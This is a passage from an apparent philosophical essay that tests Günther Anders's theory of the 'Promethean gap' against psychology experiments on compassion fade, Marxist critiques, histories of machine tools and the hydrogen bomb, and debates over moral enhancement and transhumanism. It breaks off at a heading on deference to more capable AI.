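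Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, came closer to Anders's subject. They showed Swedish students the name, age and photograph of one poor child or of two, and asked how much they would give, up to 70 kronor. In the first experiment, where the money was hypothetical, students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. When the money was real, students gave an average of 24.5 and 21.5. The second difference is small, and is statistically significant only on a test that looks for a change in the predicted direction.

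In another experiment, 107 students saw one, two and eight children in turn, while electrodes recorded activity in the muscle that draws back the cheek in a smile. Donations fell from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. The muscle was most active for one child, much less active for two, and barely less active for eight than for two. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that people give less to larger groups because they lose a positive feeling, which may be partly the pleasure of expecting to help.

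Anders had grief and remorse in mind rather than that pleasure. Västfjäll and colleagues also measured negative feeling, the closest of their measures to sorrow, and it stayed about level or rose a little. In a study with 131 students, its average rating on a scale from 0 to 5 was 2.0 for one child and 2.4 for eight unrelated children.

Only one of their experiments was about deaths. They asked 559 students in Oregon to choose between two plans for dealing with a leaking chemical train. The first plan would kill either 60 people or 40, with equal probability, and the second either 150 or none. About half chose the second plan. When its better outcome was changed from no deaths to the death of one engineer, who was named and shown in a photograph, only 34 per cent chose it. The figure was 33 per cent with two engineers and 40 per cent with three. The first named death seems to have mattered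 a great deal, while adding two more made hardly any difference. But the first death also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many students said had attracted them.

Recent studies have cast doubt on the broader claim behind this research, that people give more to an identifiable victim than to anonymous ones. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated a well-known 2007 experiment and found no such effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the estimated effect size as 0.000. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also found no difference between charitable appeals that showed one victim and appeals that showed many. In another team's repeat of a 2005 study, reading about one sick child rather than eight made no difference to the generosity of 1,835 Americans.

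### Three possible curves

To see what these results mean for Anders, suppose that one person's death produces one unit of felt loss. If feeling grew in proportion to the number of deaths, 100,000 deaths would produce 100,000 units. Feeling could fall short of this in at least three ways.

- **Square root.** Felt loss keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so 100,000 deaths weigh 316 times as much as one.
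- **Levelling off.** Felt loss grows up to some limit and then stops. If the limit is ten deaths, 100,000 deaths weigh ten times as much as one.
- **Collapse.** Felt loss shrinks as the number grows. If it halves with every tenfold increase, 100,000 deaths weigh about a thirtieth as much as one.

| Deaths | Square root | Levelling off at ten | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.5 |
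| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 10 | 0.031 |
| 200,000 | 447 | 10 | 0.025 |

Anders makes claims of different strengths, which depend on different curves. His basic claim, that feeling lags further and further behind what people can do, holds on all three. Even on the square-root curve, 100,000 deaths produce an average of only about 0.003 units of feeling per death.

Anders needs the levelling curve when he writes that a faculty reaches a limit and no longer registers any increase. The square-root curve has no such limit, so a person would feel two Hiroshimas as distinctly worse than one. But he needs the collapsing curve when he writes in the "Commandments" that "the more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." If feeling only levelled off, the hindrance would be far too weak for the deed, but it would not shrink as the deed grew.

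The donation experiments fit the levelling curve best. On a square-root curve, students who gave 24.9 kronor for one child should have given about 35 for two, but they gave 23.4. The failed replications count against the theory that one victim moves people more than eight, but they also fit the levelling curve, because if people give the same for one as for eight, their generosity has already levelled off.

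Little evidence supports the idea that compassion eventually collapses as the number of people in need grows. Västfjäll and colleagues draw a curve on which it does, but only as a hypothesis, and their largest group was eight children, too few to show what happens at 100,000.

Even the levelling may partly reflect how researchers measured it. A student with 70 kronor can't give 316 times what he gave for one child, and a scale that ends at 5 can't record so large an increase in feeling. Equal giving can also be sensible. In the study with 1,835 Americans, the treatment cost $500,000 in total whether one child needed it or eight, so a participant might have thought both cases needed the same help from him.

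### Whether the limit can move

Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne suggested in 2011 that people could feel more for large groups than they do, but protect themselves from it. In their experiments, people felt less for eight suffering children than for one only when they expected to be asked for money. In another experiment, people told to hold back their emotions showed the same drop, while people told to let themselves feel did not. This is close to Anders's suspicion that our capacity to feel is underused rather than fixed, and it is the most encouraging result for his exercises.

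Västfjäll and colleagues doubt this explanation. If people gave less because they were fending off distress, then distress should have predicted how much they gave. In their experiments it didn't, but the loss of pleasant feeling did. Each explanation could be true of some people, but only the first offers much hope that an effort of will would help.

There is also some evidence that knowing about the problem makes things worse. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people that donors tend to favour identifiable victims over statistical ones. Those people then gave less to identifiable victims and no more to statistical ones. The evidence is weak because Maier and colleagues failed to replicate this study. But Anders still runs this risk, because his books explain at length how little people feel, and readers might conclude that their sympathy for one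 person is a mistake.

Västfjäll and colleagues had more success by simply changing how they described the children. Students offered 31.8 kronor for one child and 20.0 for eight unrelated children, but 32.1 when the same eight appeared together in one photograph as a family. News photographs can also increase donations, on a larger scale. After the picture of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who drowned in September 2015, daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (2020).

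This isn't the enlargement Anders wanted, because the family of eight only brought giving back to the level of a single child. The students seem to have felt for one family rather than for eight people. Anders used the same method when he wrote about Aikichi Kuboyama, the fisherman who died after the Bikini test. A single name or photograph may move people to act, but it moves them about as much for a disaster that killed a hundred people as for one that killed a hundred thousand, so they still have to rely on the number to know which is worse.

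## The Marxist objection that capital, not technology, is to blame

Marxists object that people fail to stop a dangerous product because its owner profits from it, not because, as Anders argued, they can't imagine its effects. On the Marxist view, people need power over the owner, and they won't get it from the "moral stretching exercises" Anders proposed for training the imagination. Anders identified with the left himself and knew how far he was departing from Marx.

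### What "the human" leaves out

Dawsey wants socialists to read Anders and argue with him. Dawsey mainly objects that Anders tends to separate technology from capitalism. Anders writes that nobody is immune to the Promethean gap, whatever their rank, and Dawsey asks what happens to the conflict between workers and capitalists if everyone has the same failing. He finds no account in Anders of how firms compete and accumulate capital, or of how capital shapes the machines. He also asks who could resist if Anders's theory is right.

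The "we" in "we have built machines that outpace us" includes the director who ordered a machine, the engineer who designed it and the typist who lost her job to it. The director may be happy to be outpaced. The typist had no say in the decision, and a better imagination would only have helped her foresee her dismissal.

Dawsey thinks his questions point to a larger criticism, that Anders makes a fetish of technology, but Dawsey doesn't develop it. The phrase goes back to "commodity fetishism", Marx's term for treating the price of a coat as if it belonged to the coat, like its weight, when it depends on how people organise work and trade. Christian Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, finds a similar mistake among enthusiasts for "big data". They expect more data to reduce illness and crime, and forget that pollution, working conditions and inequality cause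 much of both.

Pessimists can make this mistake too, by blaming machines for what people do with them, just as enthusiasts give machines the credit. The strongest form of the objection to Anders is that he describes a relation between people, in which some command and others obey, as a property of machines.

Fuchs doesn't accuse Anders of blaming technology for what capital does. He reads him as a critic of capitalism, and the essay on radio and television is good evidence for this, because Anders says there that programmes make everything harmless and familiar because they are commodities. But this defence doesn't hold for the rest of volume 1. When Anders describes the worker who falls behind the conveyor belt and feels ashamed in front of the machine, he doesn't seem to say who owns it.

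### Reification

The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács developed Marx's idea in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He used the term "reification" for the way a relation between people comes to look like a thing, with its own laws that nobody can change. An employer who cuts wages and says the market left him no choice is treating many people's decisions as if they were a law of nature.

Lukács thought this error had a real basis in how people worked. Workers sell their time as a commodity, and factories divide their work into measured pieces, so they come to watch the process, and even their own abilities, like spectators. But he thought workers could recognize the error because a worker, unlike a sack of flour, can discover that he is a commodity. Lukács expected that discovery to make him a revolutionary.

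Anders claimed to be extending this theory. In Fuchs's account, people first lose control of the means of production, then feel ashamed that they are not things, and finally abase themselves before the things they have made. Only the first stage concerns property. Dawsey objects that Anders blames mechanisation instead of capitalism, which leaves the politics of his theory unclear.

Anders also changes the meaning of "reification" by extending it. Lukács used the word for a relation between people that takes on the character of a thing, while Anders uses it for a person's wish to be a thing. A follower of Lukács can therefore argue that Anders himself reifies a social relation, because the conveyor belt in his account seems to set its own speed when it is the employer who sets it.

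Anders also gives up the hope, held by many Marxists, that workers would learn in the factory that they had the same interests. He calls the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist" and describes its effect on workers as *Gleichschaltung*, the Nazis' word for bringing German institutions into line.

### Anders's reply

Marx compared society to a building whose base is the economy. The superstructure of law, politics and ideas rests on this base and often changes later, a lag that Anders thought was only one gap among many. The base consists of the forces of production, such as tools and skills, and the relations of production, which determine who owns the tools and who works for whom. Anders keeps the forces of production in his account but loses interest in the relations.

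One of his reasons is the atom bomb. In a passage Dawsey quotes, he says it would be "outright absurd" to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Marx said the economy was our fate, but Anders thinks technology has taken its place, in the East as much as in the West.

This is a weak argument, because a danger can threaten everyone and still be the work of a few. The harm so far has also been unequal. Fallout from the 1954 Bikini test came down on Japanese fishermen and on the people of Rongelap in the Marshall Islands, who had no part in building the bomb. Anders sometimes admits that particular people benefit. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* translates a passage from his letter to Klaus Eichmann about those in power "in whose interest it is to keep us in the dark". But Anders calls them shadowy figures and doesn't say who they are.

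Anders's other reason is much better. Socialists had asked who owned the factory and who got the proceeds, whereas Anders asks what it makes. If the workers at a nerve-gas plant took it over and shared the profits equally, the gas would kill just as many people, so a Marxist who cares only about property can't answer him.

A Marxist can still reply that owners decide what a factory makes. In 1976, shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that did much of its business with the military, responded to threatened job losses with a plan for about 150 other products, including kidney machines and heat pumps. Management rejected the plan, and the stewards lost because they didn't own the factory. Like Anders, they had questioned what their work produced, which is hard to reconcile with his view that workplaces breed conformists.

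### Technology as the subject of history

In Volume 2, Anders takes the argument further. The German preface calls technology the *Subjekt der Geschichte*, or "subject of history", meaning whoever makes history instead of merely living through it. Marxists had intended that role for the working class. The free English text is an unofficial translation of a Spanish translation, so its exact wording is unreliable.

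Anders says that people are now only "co-historical", meaning that they take part in events they don't direct, as cavalry horses did. He first applies the word to workers, who fought in wars that others had declared and whose children learned a history at school that wasn't their own. He then extends it to everyone, including owners, because he thinks we are all now subordinate to technology as workers once were to the ruling class.

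Anders also revises Marx's model of base and superstructure. He suggests that economic programmes may be only superstructures that serve technical requirements, in which case property would no longer belong to the base. If that is right, ending capitalism won't free anybody, because the unfreedom of modern work comes more from technology than from ownership. He also asks whether a planned economy might leave less room for freedom than a disorderly one. He admits that the question sounds reactionary, but thinks it would be cowardly to avoid it.

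The rule that supposedly governs this history is that what can be made must be made. Anders thinks people now feel obliged to make whatever they can, and would find it scandalous not to. He adds that they must also use whatever they make. No country has used a hydrogen bomb in war, but Anders counts threatening people with a weapon as using it. By that definition, even a bomb that never leaves its bunker has been used, so nothing could refute his claim that whatever is made must be used.

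The first half is easier to test, and it is false as a general law. Sweden had the scientists and the industry to build atomic bombs, worked on them for years, and gave them up in the 1960s.

Anders's own footnotes also point to profit as a cause. He says that the arms lobby in the United States presented its wish for profit as a national necessity and used false figures about Soviet weapons to win orders. Later he calls Vietnam the American arms industry's best customer. Dawsey found these motives missing from volume 1. If manufacturers have to invent an enemy to sell their weapons, then weapons evidently don't get built just because they are possible.

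### The megamachine

Anders also argues that all machines are growing into one, which he calls the megamachine. He starts with a single machine, M1. It can't run without electricity, raw materials, repairs, operators and buyers, and it runs best when all of these are as reliable as the machine itself. So people organise them to work with the same precision, and M1 and its surroundings become a larger machine, M2. But M2 has surroundings of its own, so the process repeats, and Anders sees no point at which it has to stop. In the end there would be one machine with nothing outside it, and every other machine and every person would be part of it. He thinks political totalitarianism is only an effect of this tendency.

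Anders's example is the blackout of 9 November 1965. A relay in an Ontario power station tripped, and about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States lost electricity. Anders noticed that New York's subway trains stopped while the cars kept going, because each car carried its own fuel. He concludes that the parts of a large system need emergency reserves, and that planners should look for the best size, which may be neither the smallest nor the largest.

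This advice is sensible, but it doesn't fit what he wrote in 1960, in the essay just before this one in the book. There he said that the advance towards a single machine could no longer fail. If planners can choose how large a system should be, people still direct some of what happens.

The argument also treats the growth of technical systems and the growth of companies as the same thing. Technical dependence explains why machines are connected, but not who controls them. A refinery needs a pipeline, but it doesn't need to belong to the same company as every other refinery. When the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, the refineries and pipelines stayed where they were and their owners changed.

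### Noble's machine tools

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied a case in which the question of control affected the design of the machine. He asked why American industry automated its machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts, in one way when another was possible.

In the late 1940s engineers at General Electric and elsewhere built a system called record-playback. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In the rival method, numerical control, a programmer worked out the movements as numbers and put them on punched tape, and the machinist loaded the tape. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. The US Air Force paid for the work and later bought more than a hundred of the machines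 for its contractors.

Numerical control won, and Noble argued that managers liked it because it moved decisions about the work from the shop floor to the office, where the union had less influence. It didn't work as well as they had hoped, because tools wore down and castings varied, so the machines still needed people who understood metal.

Numerical control also had a technical advantage. Record-playback could only repeat what a machinist could do, and the Air Force wanted curved aircraft parts that hardly anyone could cut accurately by hand. But most workshops made simpler things, and Noble thought record-playback would have suited many of them. "What can be made must be made" doesn't explain the choice between the two, because engineers could make both.

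The case damages Anders's theory of history more than his method. *Torturing things until they confess* (Schraube, 2005) lists Noble among the writers who show how machines can embody politics, and calls Anders a forerunner of this tradition. Anders held that important objects are "reified maxims", rules of action in solid form. Noble's milling machine fits that description well, since its rule is that the operator shall not decide. Anders would have found this rule in the machine, but Noble also asked whose rule it was.

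The Marxists have their own difficulty, because socialist states copied the same methods. Lenin recommended in 1918 that Soviet Russia study the time-and-motion system of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, and Soviet factories later used numerical control as well. Anders remarks that the socialist countries took over dehumanising ways of working unchanged. One can answer, correctly, that Soviet managers also wanted to control their workers, but then private capital can't be the whole explanation, and people who give orders may prefer such machines whoever owns the factory.

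### The hydrogen bomb in two systems

The hydrogen bomb is Anders's best case against the Marxist objection, because two hostile countries with different economic systems built it within a few years of each other. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union, which had no shareholders or private arms makers, tested a bomb with some fusion in 1953 and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

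Profit doesn't fully explain the American bomb either. The chemical company Du Pont charged its costs plus one dollar to build and run the Savannah River plant, which made material for hydrogen bombs. But other companies made a great deal of money from the bombers and missiles that carried the weapons, so capital had an interest in the arms race once it was under way.

Technical feasibility doesn't explain the US decision to build the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the government against an all-out effort to build it. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead anyway in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic bomb test, largely because he was afraid that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet knew how to make one that would work, and Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found the design only in 1951.

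What happened next fits Anders's account much better. Oppenheimer, who had opposed the project, said in 1954 that the new design had been "technically so sweet" that one could not argue about it. When people saw something like this, he explained, they went ahead and argued about what to do with it only after they had succeeded. This is almost exactly the attitude Anders describes.

Rivalry between states explains the timing better than either capital or technology. But the Marxist question about who commands and who obeys still applies to both the Soviet Union and the United States. The Soviet government used prisoners to build some of its secret nuclear sites, and the United States never asked the people of Rongelap whether they agreed to its nuclear tests.

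### Is Anders a technological determinist?

Much of volume 2 sounds like technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Anders calls the age of technocracy irrevocable and says that nobody can stop East and West from growing more alike.

Schraube says Anders often seems to fall into this kind of determinism, for example when Anders calls television pictures "cutting dies" and people the "imprints" of their devices. Schraube thinks this impression is mistaken, because Anders constantly worries about people losing their freedom, which they must therefore have. But he also says that Anders rarely finds out what people do with their machines. In an essay on pachinko, the Japanese pinball game, Anders proposes to ask the player what fascinates him, then immediately explains the fascination by changes in modern work.

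Political Theology also defends Anders against the charge, arguing that he always holds human beings responsible. Fuchs argues that for Anders technology and society shape each other. Volume 2 gives this reading some support. Anders says there that a starving Indian whose country needs tractors would be right to fight anyone who preached against technology to him. He also writes that the philosopher's task is to find the point at which a yes to technology should become a no. Looking for that point makes sense only if people can act on it.

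These defences show that Anders wasn't a consistent determinist, but he still wrote the determinist sentences, and some of his explanations depend on them. One is his account of the massacre at My Lai in March 1968, when American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Anders says that helicopter crews were allowed to wipe out villages with bombs and napalm, that the soldiers resented having to keep to stricter rules, and that they did by hand what their machines did every day. He quotes no soldier who said so. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot at My Lai who was as much a part of the war machine as anyone there, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked.

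Anders knew that the war as a whole was a problem for his theory. In a footnote he says that he still distrusts North Vietnam's victory, because it contradicts his conviction that technocracy had already won. He then plays down the victory by pointing out that the United States remained as powerful as before. But in another note he concedes that television pictures of the war had helped to turn millions of Americans against it, and that he must revise what he had written about television.

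Volume 2 contains an answer to Dawsey's question about who would resist. Anders expects automation to put most people out of work, and he defends the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. He thinks it would suit the age to replace ticket machines with clerks again, though he doubts such a revolt would succeed.

In a footnote to this passage, Anders asks whether clerks who came back to do a machine's job less well than the machine would be ashamed. He says he has never come across such shame, that it may not exist, and that he may have to withdraw the theory of Promethean shame. He would still insist that the clerks are humiliated. A Marxist could accept that, since the employer who replaced a clerk can humiliate her, whatever she feels about the machine.

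## The objection that human limits are there to be overcome

Anders wanted philosophers to chart the limits of every human faculty. Some of his opponents accept that people have these limits but see no reason to keep them. Others think people feel outdone by their machines only because nobody has taught them how the machines work.

### Brassier against Dupuy

The philosopher Ray Brassier published *Prometheanism and its Critics* in 2014. He opens by asking whether the future is still worth investing in, and answers that people who abandon the future also give up the project of the Enlightenment. He uses "Prometheanism" to mean the view that people can remake themselves and their world, with no predetermined limit. He argues mainly against the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy.

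Dupuy restates his case in *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, published by Metanexus. He worries about "converging technologies", an American research programme that combined nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, and whose supporters hoped to redesign living things, including themselves. In 1958 Hannah Arendt had predicted that future people would want to exchange human existence, "a free gift from nowhere", for something they had made. Dupuy thinks this rebellion against human existence goes deeper than the wish not to die, because the rebels object even to having been born. He cites Anders for the feeling behind it, shame at having been born instead of made.

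Dupuy himself argues that our power to act grows without limit while our ethical resources shrink at the same pace. He says that anyone who wants to rebuild the mind has to think of it as a machine, and asks in whose name a machine could decide what it ought to become. This differs from the Promethean gap, because Anders thought that our moral faculties lag behind, not that they shrink. But Dupuy has also applied the ideas of Arendt and Anders to the atomic bomb, and he considers it the most remarkable feature of our time that the difference between technologies of death and technologies of life "makes no difference".

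According to O'Sullivan in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, Brassier thinks warnings like these tacitly assume a delicate balance between what people make and what they are given, such as birth, suffering and death. The critics treat any attempt to make what was given as a sin. Brassier agrees that people are born, suffer and die, but denies that this settles how much of it they ought to put up with. He also sees no balance to respect, since nobody made the world.

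Brassier answers the question of how a machine could decide anything by arguing that rules can arise out of physical patterns and that people revise them through history. Someone could therefore regard himself as a complicated machine and still ask what he ought to do. This seems right, since psychiatrists who explain grief by brain chemistry still argue about whether they ought to treat it.

Brassier's criticism applies to only half of what Dupuy says. Dupuy rejects the complaint that scientists are "playing God", because he thinks the Bible and modern science have together done away with sacred limits, and he doesn't expect religion to bring them back. He wants a society to set its own limits, which it can do without believing that nature imposed them. But he also accuses scientists of making the distinction between life and death meaningless, and there he does seem to be protecting something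 given.

### Does the argument reach Anders?

Anders did not treat human limits as sacred. He began by denying that humans have a fixed nature, and even in 1956 he did not object to changing nature as such. Bolin adds that Anders distrusted attempts to define the human being, because rulers could use the definition to produce people who fit it. Brassier thinks that people are free to revise themselves because they have no fixed essence, while Anders thought that lacking one also made them easy for industry to remould.

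Anders's argument from the gap doesn't depend on keeping any human limit. If a bridge can bear only ten tonnes, the driver of a twenty-tonne lorry has a good reason to wait until someone strengthens it, but the limit is no reason to leave the bridge as it is. Anders reasons about the hydrogen bomb in the same way. He thinks we shouldn't have it because we can't adequately imagine it, but he would be delighted if we could strengthen our imagination. He could therefore accept Brassier's premise that the existence of a limit is no reason to keep it.

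Anders and Brassier disagree about whether understanding can come before action. O'Sullivan reports that Brassier takes from Hegel the idea that people have to upset the world's equilibrium to know anything. On this view people learn by acting, so they cannot enlarge their understanding beforehand. People learned to fly this way, and engineers learned a good deal from the crashes. But Anders had pointed out that a nuclear war would leave nobody to learn from it. Who is right about a given technology depends on whether it is more like aircraft, where people survive their mistakes and correct them, or more like the bomb. One would have to settle this case by case, and neither philosopher tries.

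Brassier has a good reply to Anders's attack on human engineering, the training of bodies to suit machines. Anders complained that people who do this give up being their own measure, but it isn't clear what measure a being without a fixed nature has. If it is whatever people happen to value now, Brassier can ask why they shouldn't come to value something else.

Anders's best answer would be that it matters how people acquire a new standard. They may choose it knowingly, or they may adopt it from a device, as the air force cadet adopts his from the aircraft. Brassier's own examples make this distinction hard to apply. He turns to J. G. Ballard's novels, whose characters go through changes that Brassier calls "savage and violent". Someone who approved of such a change after going through it might have learned something, or might have lost the judgement needed to disapprove.

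O'Sullivan, who approaches the question from art, thinks Brassier relies too much on reason and leaves feeling out. He says the same of Reza Negarestani, another philosopher who wants to take the remaking of the human further. O'Sullivan would like to see desire engineered alongside concepts. His criticism is close to Anders's, because in Brassier and Negarestani's programme reason goes ahead and feeling has to catch up later.

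### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu share much of Anders's diagnosis. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that our moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about those close to them and about the near future. They feel responsible for harm they cause directly, but much less so when thousands of others contribute to it. Their sympathy doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Today a few people could kill millions with a modern weapon, and billions can damage the climate without any of them feeling responsible.

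They write that humans don't naturally have "a moral psychology that empowers them to cope" with such problems (quoted in Andersson 2014, *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed*). They don't expect liberal democracy to solve these problems either, since voters have the same psychology.

Persson and Savulescu propose to improve people's moral motivation through what they call moral bioenhancement, in addition to ordinary moral education. *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015), a critical commentary on their book, quotes their definition of it as "pharmacological and genetic methods, like genetic selection and engineering". They mainly want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They had argued earlier that making people cleverer without making them morally better would be dangerous, because more people would be able to build terrible weapons.

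Anders can't object that a drug interferes with nature, and he too wanted to enlarge people's feelings, though by exercises of the imagination. But he thinks that people don't take in what they are doing, whereas Persson and Savulescu think that they don't care enough. A drug that made his extermination camp worker kinder might only make the man a better father, without helping him take in what he was doing at the camp.

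Persson and Savulescu could answer that they want sympathy to extend to more distant people, not just to grow stronger towards those close to us. Nobody has found a drug that does this. In 2005 researchers in Zurich had men play a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Of the 29 men who had inhaled the hormone oxytocin, 13 handed over everything, compared with 6 of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. But when another team, including one of the original researchers, repeated the study with 677 men in 2020, oxytocin made no difference to trust. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues found in 2011 that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group, the opposite of the effect Persson and Savulescu want. They knew oxytocin might have this drawback and admitted that the research was at an early stage.

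A better test would adapt the donation experiments that psychologists have used to study compassion. Researchers could give some people a drug and others a placebo, then ask both groups what they would donate to help one child, eight children or eight hundred. If the drug raised all three amounts equally, people would be more generous but no more sensitive to numbers. The drug would count as a remedy for the gap only if it made donations rise with the number of children.

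Even a drug that worked might not protect us from the danger that worries Persson and Savulescu most, a small group or a single person with a weapon of mass destruction. Suppose a million people could release a deadly virus, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. On average, ten of them will. If a drug made everyone ten times less likely to do it, the average would fall to one, but the chance of at least one release that year would still be about 63 per cent. To reduce that chance to one per cent, the drug would have to make everyone a thousand times less likely to release the virus.

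The drug would do more good in the cases that worried Anders, because a deportation or a bomb needs thousands of helpers. Suppose an organisation needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent one per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them go along is only about 0.004 per cent. Real organisations replace people who refuse, so stopping the crime would take many more refusals. Still, a modest improvement in many people would hinder a crime that needs them all, though it would do little to stop a lone murderer.

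Andersson's title contains another objection, that the short-sightedness that makes moral enhancement desirable will also make it fail. If voters are too short-sighted to pay for a stable climate, they will probably be too short-sighted to pay for a drug that cures short-sightedness, let alone take it. Persson and Savulescu saw part of this difficulty in 2008, when they suggested that safe moral enhancements, if anyone developed them, should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them. Compulsion would avoid the weakness of Anders's exercises, which are voluntary. But a government would have to run the treatment, and its members would start out as short-sighted as everyone else.

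In *Better living through chemistry*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the threat to freedom lies here, because the enhancers would wield power over the enhanced. He relies on Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, according to which a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow applies this even to Savulescu and Persson's imaginary machine, which would alter people's intentions only when they were about to do something terribly wrong. He also doubts that making people behave more pleasantly makes them moral, because alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana would then count as moral enhancers too.

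Anders would probably have agreed with Sparrow about the power, given what he wrote about Nazi propaganda.

### Transhumanism as shame

Some admirers of technology want to change much more than our morals. *Prometheus and Gaia* describes futurists who see a widening gap between ever faster technology and a static conception of human nature, and who therefore welcome leaving behind the human as we know it. Anders's diagnosis was similar, but he dreaded that outcome.

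In an essay published by Bard College, Babette Babich thinks that such people are acting out Promethean shame. Her example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to merge with computers. She reads him as a cheerful version of the people Anders described, who she says want to be products, perhaps with serial numbers, so that they can replace their worn parts and upgrade themselves. She also notes that Kurzweil sells technology. Michael Hauskeller and Anders's translator Christopher John Müller have also connected transhumanism with this shame.

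Some transhumanists do sound like Anders's air force instructor. In 2017 the businessman Elon Musk told an audience in Dubai that people would have to merge with machines to remain relevant. Another businessman, Bryan Johnson, is trying to postpone his death. According to Triple Ampersand's *The Rationalist Road to Madness* (2025), he has used gene therapy, plasma transfusions and up to 100 supplements a day, and uses data to optimise every part of his life.

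The obvious reply is that people can want to be better without despising what they are. Roots of Progress' *The unlimited horizon part 2* argues that we have no biological reason to accept ageing, with its weaker bones and failing eyes and ears. It suggests that a new treatment might give everyone as many healthy years as they choose, and that we should then try to rise far above what is now normal. This argument doesn't compare people with machines. Someone who wants good hearing at ninety presumably wants to hear what his friends are saying, and he needn't mind that a microphone picks up sound better or that he was born rather than made.

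A story in Babich's essay supports this reply better than it supports her own argument. Anders remembered returning from France at fifteen, during or just after the First World War, and seeing a row of men at a railway station who seemed to begin at the hips. They were soldiers who had lost their legs, and someone had leaned them against the wall to wait for the train home. Babich calls them transhumans, who don't need to be told that their wheelchairs and artificial limbs are part of them. But a soldier who wants new legs isn't ashamed of his birth. If a surgeon then offered him better legs than the ones he was born with, it would be odd to call his acceptance contempt for humanity.

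Johnson doesn't behave like someone who wants to get out of sight, either, since he publishes his medical measurements. Anders could only reply with his claim that people hide their shame.

A more useful question is whether people would still want an improvement if no machine outdid them. Kurzweil might well want to live longer even in a world without computers, as the alchemists did when they looked for an elixir of life. Musk's reason for merging with machines would disappear if the machines were worse than we are. Only motives like Musk's can fit Anders's theory, and some of those may be prudence or fear of losing a job rather than shame. Anders differs from the transhumanists in his premise that people who want to improve themselves have taken their standard from machines. That is true of some transhumanists, but Babich treats it as true of the whole movement.

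### Simondon and technical culture

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon agreed with Anders that modern people are estranged from their machines, but he blamed ignorance. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), he says that educated people contradict themselves by seeing machines as mere lumps of useful matter while also imagining them as robots with hostile intentions. A person who has learned to look at paintings can see what the painter was trying to do, but hardly anyone learns to look at an engine that way.

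Simondon gives the example of an air-cooled engine. In early engines, the fins on the cylinder head only removed heat. In later engines they also stiffen the head, so engineers can make its wall thinner, which improves cooling. He calls this development "concretisation", meaning that each part comes to do several jobs and the parts support one another. Someone who can follow this development sees a series of problems that people have solved. For Simondon, a machine consists of human gestures that its makers have fixed in working structures.

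This offers another explanation of T., the man who lowered his eyes at the technical exhibition. T. saw finished devices working but not the failed versions that came before them, so the devices seemed to owe nothing to people as clumsy as himself. Simondon would have let him take one apart. When Simondon taught at a school in Tours in the early 1950s, he set up a workshop where his pupils built a television receiver. He thought everyone should learn how a self-regulating machine works, just as they learn theorems in mathematics.

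Simondon also rejected the idea of perfection that makes people look inferior in Anders's examples. He considered full automation a low form of technical perfection, because an automatic machine can do only what its designers foresaw. The behaviour of a better machine is not fully fixed in advance, so it can respond to information from outside, and people have to coordinate it with other machines as a conductor leads an orchestra. If he is right, the instructor who called the human being a "faulty construction" misunderstood both the aircraft and the cadet.

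Anders's theory requires that people can understand a machine and still feel inferior to it, or still fail to grasp what it does. Simondon explains the shame at least as well as Anders does. Someone who had no part in making a machine, but knows how it works, can at least appreciate what its makers did. But that knowledge won't help the worker at the conveyor belt, who can know all about the motor and still miss his grip.

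Technical education seems to do much less to narrow the gap. The physicists who designed the hydrogen bomb understood it better than anyone, and if Oppenheimer was right that the design was "technically so sweet", their understanding was part of the attraction. Simondon, who wanted people to study whole systems, could reply that the physicists knew the device but not the system of airfields, governments and targets it belonged to. But an air force planner knows that system well, and Anders would say that the planner "only" knows it.

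Simondon has his own explanation for why people hand decisions to machines. He writes that someone who wants to dominate other people calls up a machine in human form, then abdicates before it and delegates his humanity to it. This resembles Anders's story about General MacArthur and the "electric brain", but Simondon starts from the desire for power and Anders from a feeling of inferiority.

A psychologist could test both men's claims by comparing people who understand a machine with people who don't. If Simondon is right about shame, a mechanic should feel less inferior to an engine than a visitor to an exhibition does. If Anders is right about the gap, weapons engineers should be no better than anyone else at taking in the number of people their weapons would kill. Both predictions could be true. Simondon's cure also requires teachers who understand the machine. In 1958 he could assume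 such teachers existed, because he was writing about engines and radio valves.

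## Whether shame explains deference to more capable AI

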